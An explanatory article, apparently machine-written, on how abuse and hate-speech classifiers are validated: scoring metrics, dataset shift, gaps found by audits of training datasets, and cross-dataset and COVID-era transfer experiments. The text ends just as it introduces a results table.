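# Validation sets and in-situ data for keeping abuse classifiers robust to unseen forms of abuse

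## What abuse classifiers do and how they are tested

Abusive language includes hate speech, harassment, threats, insults and similar content. Hate speech is abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, or that the writer thinks they belong to. An abuse classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is abusive. Website operators use these classifiers because no team of moderators can read everything users post, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse there is.

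Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning. People label a collection of comments as abusive or not, and a training algorithm adjusts a statistical model until its output agrees with most of the labels. Abuse takes many forms, which differ in target, wording, topic or manner of expression. Some abuse is implicit, with no slurs or open insults, so a reader has to infer the hostility from meaning or context. Users also keep inventing new forms, so every training collection leaves some out. Developers check a model during development with validation data, which are labelled examples they keep out of training. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) concludes that, because training collections are incomplete, developers should value validation data more highly than in other fields and take some of it from the place where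 the classifier will run.

### From a text to a decision

Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard tool for research on abuse. A user sends it a short text and gets back a number between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

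Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, with no information about who is speaking, who the target is or what came earlier in the conversation (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). "You're dead" gets the same score from a friend in the middle of a game as from a stranger. The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments on a given site are abusive, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, which few comment sections resemble. The score does not measure severity either. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, or for its likely effect alone, while the public definition requires both. Because a classifier learns from its labels, its scores can depart from the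 published definition.

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a decision. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, offers a plugin that rejects any comment with a toxicity score above a set value, 0.8 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent comments, so the best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Vidgen and Derczynski note that banning users by accident may hurt a community more than letting some abuse through, while a system that detects racist hate speech poorly harms the community in another way.

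Some operators let the classifier act alone. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU between July and December 2025 for breaches of all its rules, including those on abuse, and Social Media Today reported that automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review. Other operators use classifier scores to queue content for human moderators or to approve harmless comments. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) recounts that when the New York Times introduced Perspective in 2017, the tool reportedly approved about 20% of incoming comments automatically. Meta has begun testing moderation tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A language model that works from a written policy may need few labelled examples for training, but its operator still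 needs some to measure how often it is wrong.

Researchers often use abuse classifiers as measuring instruments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Social scientists used it to measure online discourse in 50 of them, developers used it to filter the training text of language models in 29, and researchers used it to grade such models or probe them for failures in 61. Any error in the classifier then carries over into the findings. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every update, and when other researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

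### Training, validation and test sets

Validation sets and test sets are both held-out data, meaning labelled data that developers keep out of training. Developers use a validation set during development to choose between models, set thresholds and look for errors. They leave the test set untouched until the end, then use it to measure the performance they report. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) write in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the test data should ideally have the same mix of classes as the population the classifier is meant for, though that mix is usually unknown.

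Most researchers make all three sets by randomly splitting one dataset. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) is typical. One of its datasets has 6,394 items in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), labelled for cyberbullying. A 70/10/20 split gives roughly 4,480 for training, 640 for validation and 1,280 for testing. Performance on the validation set determines when training stops, and performance on the test set is the headline result. The split is stratified, meaning each set has the same share of abuse (54%).

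A test of this kind measures performance on more of the same data. All three parts come from the same platforms and the same months, and the same people labelled them under the same instructions. If the collectors never gathered a certain form of abuse, it is missing from the test set too, so failing to recognise it does not lower the classifier's score. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, state that the procedure assumes training data, test data and future cases all come from one distribution. They conclude from experiments across datasets that this assumption is false for hate speech and that researchers had severely overestimated their models. Justen and colleagues object that a random split also ignores time. It lets the model train on comments from the same period as the test, whereas a working classifier always faces later comments. A marked fall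 in performance on data that differ from the training data is called a generalisation failure, and a random split is poorly suited to revealing one.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a classifier runs over 1,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, and flags 160. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not abusive | 80 | 820 | 900 |
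| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all content that is abusive, is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are abusive, 80 out of 160, or 0.50. Recall is the share of abusive items that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 80 out of 900, or about 0.09. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 0.90, but a program that never flagged anything would also score 0.90. This has some practical importance because EU law requires online services to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains.

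F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 for the abusive class is 0.62. Many papers instead report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the abusive and harmless classes. The harmless class is easy to classify here, with an F1 of 0.94, so macro-F1 is 0.78, and a reader who confuses the two measures will overestimate the classifier. A classifier's behaviour can also change a lot while its F1 stays nearly the same. If a higher threshold left 50 abusive and 10 harmless comments flagged, precision would rise to 0.83 and recall would drop to 0.50, but F1 would only rise from 0.62 to 0.63.

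Precision without recall is little help in judging how much abuse a classifier misses. TikTok put the precision of its automated enforcement at 97.6%, but it could have reached that figure by catching nearly all violations or only a small part of them. Recall is an average over every form of abuse in the set. In the table, it is 0.80 whether the 20 missed comments are a random scatter or every comment that used one particular coded nickname. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) concludes from real data that a model able to recognise hate speech in aggregate may not recognise each form equally well.

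Two other metrics, AUC and average precision, measure how well the classifier ranks items and need no threshold. AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abusive item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. For random ranking, it equals the prevalence, which is 0.10 in the example. The two metrics can differ widely when abuse is rare, because lower prevalence reduces the same classifier's precision but not its recall or false positive rate. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, gives an example with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

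Many researchers infer that average precision is simply the better measure for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that this is wrong as a general rule. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen abusive item, FPR(t) the share of harmless items that score above t, R(t) the share of all items that score above t, and π the prevalence. Taking the average E over abusive items:

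AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

Average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / R(t)]

Average precision differs from AUC in dividing by R(t), which is small when t is high because few items score above it. A false positive near the top of the ranking therefore lowers average precision much more than one further down, whereas every wrongly ordered pair lowers AUC by the same amount. This makes average precision suitable for a short review queue, where only the top of the ranking matters. It is less suitable for finding unfamiliar abuse, because abuse that a classifier does not recognise tends to get low scores, where improvements raise average precision least. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by average precision can favor groups in which positive cases are more common. Their simulations supported this, but results on real datasets were mixed where the groups' rates were similar.

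### Three ways that use can differ from training

Here x is a text and y is its correct label. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which introduces a fashion dataset, defines three ways the data in use can differ from the training data.

In covariate shift, the distribution of content, p(x), changes while the labelling rule, p(y|x), stays the same. In spring 2020, for example, newspaper comments often contained words such as "coronavirus" and "quarantine", which were rare in the 2019 comments on which a classifier might have been trained.

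The rate of abuse, p(y), can change while the distribution of comments within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a classifier might be trained on a collection in which half the comments are abusive, then used on a forum where one in 200 is.

The rule for what counts as abuse can change, which changes p(y|x). For example, a newspaper's managers might decide to tolerate rougher language, so a remark that moderators rejected in May would be acceptable in June. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest change for any learning system to handle, since nothing in the training procedure can prepare the system for it.

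Terms vary between papers. Justen and colleagues call a new rule "real" concept drift and group changes in content and rate as "virtual" drift. In this field, drift means any of these changes over time, but the same differences arise when a developer moves a classifier from one platform to another.

The distinction matters because each kind of change takes different evidence to detect. New vocabulary shows up in unlabelled text, but a new rule may leave the text unchanged, and then only fresh labels can reveal it. The kinds of change are also harder to separate than the formulas suggest. When users turn an innocent word into a coded insult, the site's policy stays the same, but the same text now deserves a different label, so the rule has changed for a classifier that takes only text as input. Even a measured rise in the rate may not be a real increase. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*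 (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

### The advice on validation and live data

Near the end of their review of 63 training datasets, Vidgen and Derczynski briefly advise practitioners on validation sets. They write that because abusive language is so varied, a classifier is more likely to meet things that its training set did not contain, so "a validation set is of extra value". To make the validation set match a particular application, developers should consider adding some "live, *in situ* data" to it, and even to the training set. This data is content from the live setting in which the classifier runs or will run.

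A validation set drawn at random from the training collection has the same gaps as the rest of that collection, so it rarely contains forms of abuse the model has not seen. It can reveal that a model has memorised its examples, but it gives almost no information about how the model will perform on a forum outside the collection. Live data from a site can contain the missing forms and reflect the site's own rate of abuse. If the site's moderators label the data, it can also reflect the site's own definition of abuse.

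Vidgen and Derczynski argued for using live validation data but did not test its effect by comparing classifiers trained with and without it. They also do not specify in the passage how much data to take, how to draw it or how often to replace it. Their reasoning is plausible, but their review does not show how large the benefit would be.

They suggest that live data may also go into training, but an item used for training can no longer serve for validation. Training has already fitted the model to that item's label, so a correct answer on it is not evidence that the model will classify new comments correctly. An operator with 2,000 labelled live comments therefore has to divide them between training and validation. This separation is easy to break by accident. Yin and Zubiaga describe a once leading hate speech model whose developers had extracted features from the training and test data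 together. When other researchers applied it to a different dataset, its F1 fell by around 30 points, although part of that drop must come from the change of dataset.

Validation data also become less reliable with reuse, though to a lesser degree. If a developer tries 50 models and keeps the one with the best validation score, that score is partly luck. The same is true of the score after a threshold is tuned on the validation set. A fair estimate of live performance therefore requires another batch of live comments as a test set, which the 2020 advice does not mention.

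## What audits of training datasets show is missing

Researchers audit training datasets by cataloguing what they contain and comparing that with the range of abuse people post.

### How abuse varies

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) classifies abusive language by its target and by how explicit it is. Directed abuse attacks a particular person or organisation, while generalised abuse attacks a category of people, such as an ethnic group. Both can be explicit, using slurs or other plainly abusive words, or implicit, relying on sarcasm, stereotypes or ambiguous words.

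| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "stop editing this, you dumbass" | "you're intelligence is so breathtaking" |
| Generalised | "Women drivers are all idiots" | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

The remark about women drivers is invented, and the other examples come from published research. Both implicit examples depend on context that is missing when a classifier's only input is the comment. The compliment was a sarcastic response to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer, and "them" refers to an ethnic group.

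Abuse also varies within each cell of the table. Waseem and colleagues expect the vocabulary of abuse against trans people to differ from that of abuse against Latin Americans. Even abuse against a single target varies in topic. Vidgen and Derczynski note that hostility to Muslims may draw on tropes about terrorism or sexism. Abuse varies by platform too, because tweets have to be short, and forums such as Gab and 4chan tolerate open racism that larger platforms try to remove.

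The same words can be abusive or harmless depending on who writes them and where. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that one short form of "Pakistani" is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK. Some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, and some slurs are common in African American English with no hostile meaning. Someone who quotes an insult to report it repeats the abuser's exact words. Irony can mock bigotry or disguise it, and Vidgen and Derczynski cite a study that found it in 11% of hateful Italian tweets.

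Users also disguise words to get past filters, either by misspelling them or by agreeing on innocent substitutes. On 4chan, "skype" became a stand-in for a slur against Jews. Adding it to a list of banned words would also block people talking about video calls. In their 2021 review, Yin and Zubiaga cite an analysis of abuse that several classifiers missed, which found rare or unknown words in 30% of the Wikipedia comments and 43% of the tweets. These figures alone do not show that the words caused the misses, since the abuse that the classifiers caught may contain such words too.

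Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured how often held-out posts contained words that were absent from the training posts. In comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the rate was 12.2% for abusive posts and 4.2% for harmless ones. They infer that abusive writers choose words more creatively, but part of the gap is probably an artefact. In their second dataset, the rate for all posts together was 2.7%, lower than for harmless posts (2.8%) or abusive posts (9.3%) alone. This suggests that they compared each class only with training posts of the same class. There were roughly a tenth as many abusive posts, so the vocabulary built from them would have been smaller and more words would have counted as absent.

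### What the review of 63 datasets found

Vidgen and Derczynski searched three databases of research papers, most recently in February 2020, for public datasets that could train an abuse classifier. They defined abuse broadly, to include hate speech, harassment, trolling, bullying and profanity. Two researchers screened the papers and a third tried to obtain the data. They found 63 datasets, all released between 2016 and 2020.

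Twitter supplied data for 39 of the 63 datasets, mainly because it made bulk collection easy. Facebook supplied data for six, and Reddit and YouTube for one each. English was the most common language, with 25 datasets, followed by Arabic with six and Italian with five. None were in Russian or Farsi. The smallest dataset had 469 posts and the largest 17 million. All but one contained only text, although people also express abuse through images and memes. The documentation for only three datasets suggested that annotators saw the whole conversation. For the rest, annotators probably had to judge irony and quotation from a single post.

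In the datasets Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, an average of 36.7% of the content was abusive, with a range from 1% to 100%. They put the rate on live platforms at probably under 1%, depending on the community. The two datasets with 1% abuse came from a project that had not searched for abuse. They also found that collectors had sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so a classifier may learn a right-wing style of writing along with the features of hate speech.

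Counts like these can show that a language, platform or target is missing, but not how many errors the gap will cause on a working site. A missing dialect causes no errors on a site where nobody writes in it, and a model pretrained on large amounts of general text may recognise some insults that its labelled examples lack. The review also gives every dataset equal weight, although three of them dominate research. Auditors can only look for forms of abuse they have thought of.

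Some datasets also shrink after release. Several widely used Twitter datasets include only labels and tweet ID numbers, so each new user has to download the text again and cannot retrieve deleted tweets. By one estimate that Vidgen and Derczynski cite, a dataset of replies to hate speech lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months. They expect abusive posts to disappear faster than harmless ones, and overt abuse faster than covert abuse, because platforms are more likely to remove it. A later download would then contain a smaller share of abuse, and a larger share of that abuse would be implicit. This inference is plausible, but they give no measurements of which posts disappeared. If it is right, two teams can report results on the same named dataset after testing on quite different material.

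Moderation also affects a dataset before its release. Most collectors take public posts after platforms have removed most of the illegal content.

### How keyword searches shape a classifier

Dataset creators often search for keywords because abuse is rare and searching reduces the number of posts that annotators have to label. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in 200 is abusive and a researcher wants 1,000 abusive examples. Annotators would have to label about 200,000 randomly chosen posts. If a third of the posts returned by a search for slurs are abusive, they would have to label only about 3,000. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) found that the creators of 73 out of 135 datasets had selected posts by keyword.

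If a keyword search is the only source of posts, annotators never see abuse that misspells or avoids the keywords. A classifier trained on these posts gives the keywords a lot of weight if they appear mostly in abusive examples. It then tends to miss abuse without the keywords and to flag harmless posts that contain them. A validation set split from the same collection reveals few of these errors.

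Keywords do not have to be slurs to have this effect. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained the same type of classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on held-out posts from the same dataset. They used a list of abusive words to estimate how much of the abuse was explicit. Macro-F1 was generally lower where explicit abuse was less common, falling from 0.88 on Wikipedia comments (77% explicit) to 0.70 on Facebook posts (33%). The exception was Waseem and Hovy's Twitter dataset, then the most frequently used in the field, on which the classifier scored 0.80 even though only 44% of the abuse was explicit.

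Waseem and Hovy collected tweets by searching for topics likely to attract abuse, and their dataset contained many sexist tweets about female football commentators. In that dataset, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and tested the classifier on 500 new, randomly sampled tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but the researchers checked the tweets by hand and found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. Even if the classifier caught every abusive tweet, its precision was no higher than about 7%.

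Removing 25 topic words from the dataset reduced macro-F1 from 0.80 to 0.75, and removing the 17 original search terms reduced it to 0.76. These drops understate the problem, because other misleading words remained. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the dataset's sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could also do well by recognising their styles. Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing on a different dataset, where these shortcuts stop working and scores fall.

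Their comparison of the six datasets is weaker evidence than the football test, because the datasets differ in platform as well as in sampling. Razo and Kübler separated the effects of platform and sampling by applying both sampling methods to the same source. With Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 under near-random sampling and 0.52 under topic sampling. With news-site comments, the figures were 0.34 and 0.29. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect in both cases, but the difference between the sources was larger than the difference between the methods. The share of abuse, which affects F1, also varied between samples.

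Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on the estimates of explicit abuse. In a sample of Wikipedia comments, they found that 77% of the harmless comments contained at least one supposedly abusive word from the list Wiegand and colleagues had used. Native speakers who checked a shorter version of the list disagreed with the classification of 269 of its 551 words, including "aloof" and "gossip". The percentages above are therefore rough at best, although Wiegand and colleagues had inspected a sample by hand and thought the ranking of the datasets would hold.

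Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, traced the effect of keywords from sampling to a classifier's mistakes. They used lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words to examine three English Twitter datasets. They separated abuse, which they define as intentional and which includes hate speech, from merely offensive language. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Dataset | How the collectors found posts | Abuse with no keyword | Harmless posts with a keyword |
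|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Search for slurs, plus the timelines of users it found | 2% | 96% |
| Founta | Random sample, then boosted using slurs, swearing and negative sentiment | 46% | 8% |
| AbuseEval | Mostly indirect phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control" | 74% | 6% |

The Davidson dataset has only 22 examples of abuse without a keyword. Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, on each of the three datasets. All three classifiers tended to label posts without keywords as harmless, including the abusive ones. This happened even with AbuseEval, where most of the abuse contained no keyword. Collecting more abuse without keywords may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

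The classifier trained on Davidson was the least likely to wrongly flag harmless posts containing keywords, although Davidson's collectors had relied on slurs the most. Nearly all of the dataset's harmless examples contain a keyword, so a keyword does little to predict the correct label. Its annotators were also told not to judge by words alone, whereas Founta's annotators began with only brief definitions, and their labels followed the keywords closely. The classifier trained on Founta wrongly flagged such posts most often. A keyword search therefore harms a classifier most when the harmless examples lack the keywords or when annotators treat the keywords as proof of abuse. With only three datasets, which also differ in size and class balance, the experiment cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of labelling.

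### Whether coverage has improved

Later audits cover more datasets, but their totals do not form a clean trend.

| Audit | Datasets | Using Twitter | In English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020 | 63 | 62% | 40% |
| Yu and colleagues, 2024 | 492 | 55% | 61% |
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2024 | 75, in eight languages | 64% | 39% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 135 | 52% | Most common language |

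Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, reviewed papers published up to March 2022. They included datasets that were never made public and searched only for papers written in English, which may help explain the high share of English datasets they found. Almost every dataset they found from before 2017 was in English, but after 2018 the languages outside the top five together had almost as many new datasets each year as English. Tonneau and colleagues report that the English share of datasets in the eight languages they studied fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. All of these audits agree that datasets in other languages have become more numerous, but Wang and colleagues found no decline in the English share. They suggest that different search methods may explain the disagreement.

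New datasets fill some gaps. *AfriHate* (2025) introduces datasets in 15 African languages, labeled by native speakers. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) combines posts from X and the Chinese platform Weibo. This broadens coverage of platforms and languages, but 54% of the dataset is hateful, so it doesn't show how rare hate speech is on either site.

Even when a language has several datasets, they can leave out most of the places where people speak it. Tonneau and colleagues used location data to estimate where users who posted the English, Arabic and Spanish tweets in the datasets they surveyed lived. Most who wrote in English were in the United States or the United Kingdom, most who wrote in Arabic were in Jordan, and most who wrote in Spanish were in Chile or Spain. For English, they could locate the users behind only 8% of the posts, so the exact shares are uncertain.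 They also could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets they identified, or 38% of the Portuguese ones.

Coverage of targets has broadened since 2017, but Yu and colleagues found that it still centred on race (38% of datasets), gender (35%) and religion (32%). Few datasets covered age, disability, social class or body image. They also searched the hateful posts in 15 widely used English datasets for words associated with different groups. In datasets that declared their targets, a single undeclared category accounted for up to 16% of those posts. The word search was crude, with a precision of 68% in a check of 33 posts, but it suggests that dataset descriptions don't reliably state which groups the hateful posts target.

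A dataset may also name a target group but contain few examples of it. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a widely used English dataset, the three most common target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten rarest for 2.7% combined. One response is to have language models write the missing examples. HateBenchSet, which was made this way, covers 34 groups more evenly but has only 7,838 examples, and *PersonaHate* warns that a classifier may learn the quirks of the model that wrote them.

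Researchers also still rely on old posts. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a large study of hate speech detection across languages, uses public datasets collected between about 2016 and 2023, mostly from Twitter. These datasets lack the coded terms that users have invented since then.

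## Experiments that test classifiers on other datasets and new topics

Researchers measure how many errors the gaps in a training dataset cause by testing the trained classifier on another dataset that different people collected, often on a different topic or platform.

### How a cross-dataset test works

To measure how much worse a classifier does on dataset B because it was trained on dataset A, a researcher can train a second classifier on B and compare both classifiers' scores on the same held-out posts from B. The difference between the first classifier's scores on held-out posts from A and on B is easy to misread, because B may be harder or easier than A.

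In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) ran this test on four English Twitter datasets: Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, and OLID. OLID has 14,100 tweets labelled for offensive language, many of them political. They reduced every label to abusive or not abusive and fine-tuned BERT on each dataset separately. The table gives macro-F1.

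| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Founta | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The OLID classifier scored higher on Founta's tweets (0.92) than on its own (0.77) because Founta's tweets are easier to classify. The classifier trained on Founta's tweets scored 0.93 on them. When classifiers are compared on the same test set, as in each column of the table, the one trained on a different dataset scores lower in all 12 transfers. The losses range from 2 to 41 points (hundredths of F1) and average 18.

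Classifiers transferred best between Founta and OLID, probably because the two datasets overlap in content. About 6,600 of Founta's tweets match the search terms used to collect OLID. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset did worst on all three of the other datasets. When Swamy and colleagues downloaded that dataset, only 17 of its 1,972 racist tweets were still available, compared with 2,910 of its 3,383 sexist tweets, so almost all the abuse the classifier learned from was sexist. A single account had written nearly all the racist tweets, and the loss of that account would explain why so few remained.

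### What the early experiments found

Cross-dataset tests also exposed mistakes in how researchers had validated their models. In 2019 Arango, Pérez and Poblete re-examined the once leading model by Badjatiya and colleagues. According to Yin and Zubiaga, a neural network first learned a numerical representation of each word by training on hate speech classification, and a set of decision trees then classified tweets from those representations. The developers had used the test tweets along with the training data in the first stage, which made the published score on the Waseem and Hovy dataset too high. The model's score fell by around 30 points on HatEval, a dataset of tweets about women and immigrants.

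A network by Zhang and colleagues beat earlier models on six datasets, each time with training and test data from the same source. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tested it on datasets other than the one it was trained on, and its macro-F1 dropped by more than 30 points.

An overall score can also hide a failure on particular forms of abuse. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, then tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Macro-F1 was 0.90, but the classifier caught 94% of the tweets that Founta's annotators had labelled abusive, 62% of those they had labelled hateful, 35% of the racist tweets and 26% of the sexist ones. The tweets labelled abusive made up 72% of all the abuse in the test, so they largely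 determined the overall score.

They then sorted the Wikipedia comments by subject with a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They found that 54% of the comments concerned Wikipedia's own business, such as editing, sources and page deletion. Few of these were toxic. Removing the harmless ones from the training data improved the results on every class of tweet.

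| Class of tweet | Correct after training on all comments | Correct without the harmless Wikipedia-specific ones |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% |
| Normal (Founta) | 96% | 97% |

The gains are small, but a developer who validated only on held-out comments from Wikipedia, the training source, would have missed them. Macro-F1 on those comments was 0.89 whether the classifier was trained with or without the removed comments.

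Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) compared four types of model, including BERT and the older support vector machine. Yin and Zubiaga report that BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT tended to transfer best in this study, though a simpler model sometimes did better on a particular pair of datasets. Broad labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "abusive" transferred better than narrower hate speech labels. This agrees with the drop from 94% to 26% in the Wikipedia experiment, and suggests that what classifiers learn about general rudeness transfers more easily than what they learn about particular prejudices.

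### A new topic: anti-Asian abuse during COVID-19

Datasets that differ in topic usually also differ in age, platform and labelling. The pandemic made it somewhat easier to isolate the effect of topic, because it gave people on the same platforms new subjects for hostility. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, considered an operator whose classifier was already running when the pandemic began. They trained two general classifiers on pre-pandemic data, one on 43,737 Wikipedia comments and the other on 62,103 of Founta's tweets. Both used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

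They tested these classifiers on two collections of pandemic tweets. East-Asian Prejudice has 20,000 tweets labelled for hostility towards East Asian people or entities, and COVID-HATE has 2,319 labelled for hate speech. The researchers read the abusive tweets in COVID-HATE and in a sample of East-Asian Prejudice. They classed a tweet as explicit if it contained profanity, insults or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abuse without knowing about the pandemic. In COVID-HATE, 85% of the abuse was explicit, compared with 8% in the East-Asian Prejudice sample. An example of implicit abuse is "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus".

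The vocabulary differed in the same way. Nejadgholi and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent words in each dataset's abusive posts, leaving out very common words such as "the". COVID-HATE shared 33 of its words with the Wikipedia comments and 35 with Founta, and about a quarter of the shared words were profane or hateful. East-Asian Prejudice shared only 15 with the Wikipedia comments and 19 with Founta, all of them ordinary words such as "people" and "need". The two pandemic datasets shared 50 words with each other, including "wuhan" and "chinavirus".

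| Training data | East-Asian Prejudice (mostly implicit): F1 | AUC | COVID-HATE (mostly explicit): F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| COVID-HATE | 0.62 | 0.86 | – | – |
| Founta | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Wikipedia | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, explicit abuse only | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that general classifiers cope fairly well with explicit abuse on a new topic but fail on implicit abuse. The F1 scores exaggerate this contrast, because F1 rises with the rate of abuse in the test set, and abuse makes up 43% of COVID-HATE, the explicit set, but 19% of East-Asian Prejudice, the implicit one. A program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 score of 0.60 on COVID-HATE and 0.32 on East-Asian Prejudice. The general classifiers did only a little better than such a program on the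 explicit set and slightly worse on the implicit one. By AUC, which does not depend on the rate of abuse, they scored 4 to 10 points higher on the explicit set than on the implicit one.

The comparison within East-Asian Prejudice is much more reliable because every classifier labelled the same tweets. A classifier trained on that dataset reached an AUC of 0.94, while the general classifiers reached 0.69 and 0.64. COVID-HATE was too small to split into training and test sets, so no one knows what a classifier trained on it would have scored, or how much of the general classifiers' poor performance on it came from hard examples.

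The result for the COVID-HATE classifier may matter most to an operator. It was trained on only 2,319 labelled tweets about the new topic, and most of the abuse in them was explicit, yet it scored 0.86 on the collection where most abuse was implicit. Those tweets were more useful for training than Founta's general dataset, which also came from Twitter and was 27 times as large. This supports using recent, relevant data, though the researchers didn't test whether the tweets would also be useful for validation.

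### Choosing new training examples by their explicitness

People can label only some of the posts on a new topic. Active learning uses the current classifier's scores to choose which ones, usually those on which the classifier is least confident. Nejadgholi and colleagues suspected that this method would miss a lot of implicit abuse, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about it. They wanted to find posts unlike the explicit abuse that the classifier already recognised.

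The researchers began with a technique from image recognition that measures whether a classifier associates a concept with a label. RoBERTa turns each tweet into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the classifier computes an abuse score from it. To represent a concept such as explicit anti-Asian abuse, they collected 100 examples and averaged the vectors of a few drawn at random. For each of 2,000 unrelated tweets, they then calculated whether moving its vector slightly towards the concept would raise its abuse score. The result is the share of tweets whose score would rise, averaged over 1,000 random draws of the examples.

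For explicit anti-Asian abuse, the share was 0.92 with the Founta classifier and 0.96 with the Wikipedia classifier. For implicit abuse from East-Asian Prejudice, it was 0.00 with both. With the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice, the share was 0.87 for this implicit abuse but 0.00 for general hate speech from before the pandemic, so training only on the new topic also left a gap.

The degree of explicitness adapts this measure to a single post. The researchers averaged the new post's vector, r_new, with those of two explicit examples:

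v = (r₁ + r₂ + r_new) / 3

Degree of explicitness = average share of tweets x for which ∇h(x) · v > 0

Here h is the abuse score, and ∇h(x) is the direction in which the score of tweet x rises fastest. The average is over random choices of the two explicit examples. If the new post is explicit abuse, v still points towards explicit abuse and the result stays close to 1. If the post is something else, it pulls v away and the result drops. On posts that the researchers had sorted by hand, this measure gave implicit and explicit abuse different distributions, while the classifier's confidence had indistinguishable distributions for the two.

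They next retrained the Wikipedia classifier with 1,000 to 6,000 tweets from the East-Asian Prejudice training set, choosing either the least explicit tweets or those with the lowest confidence. The table shows the best result for each method.

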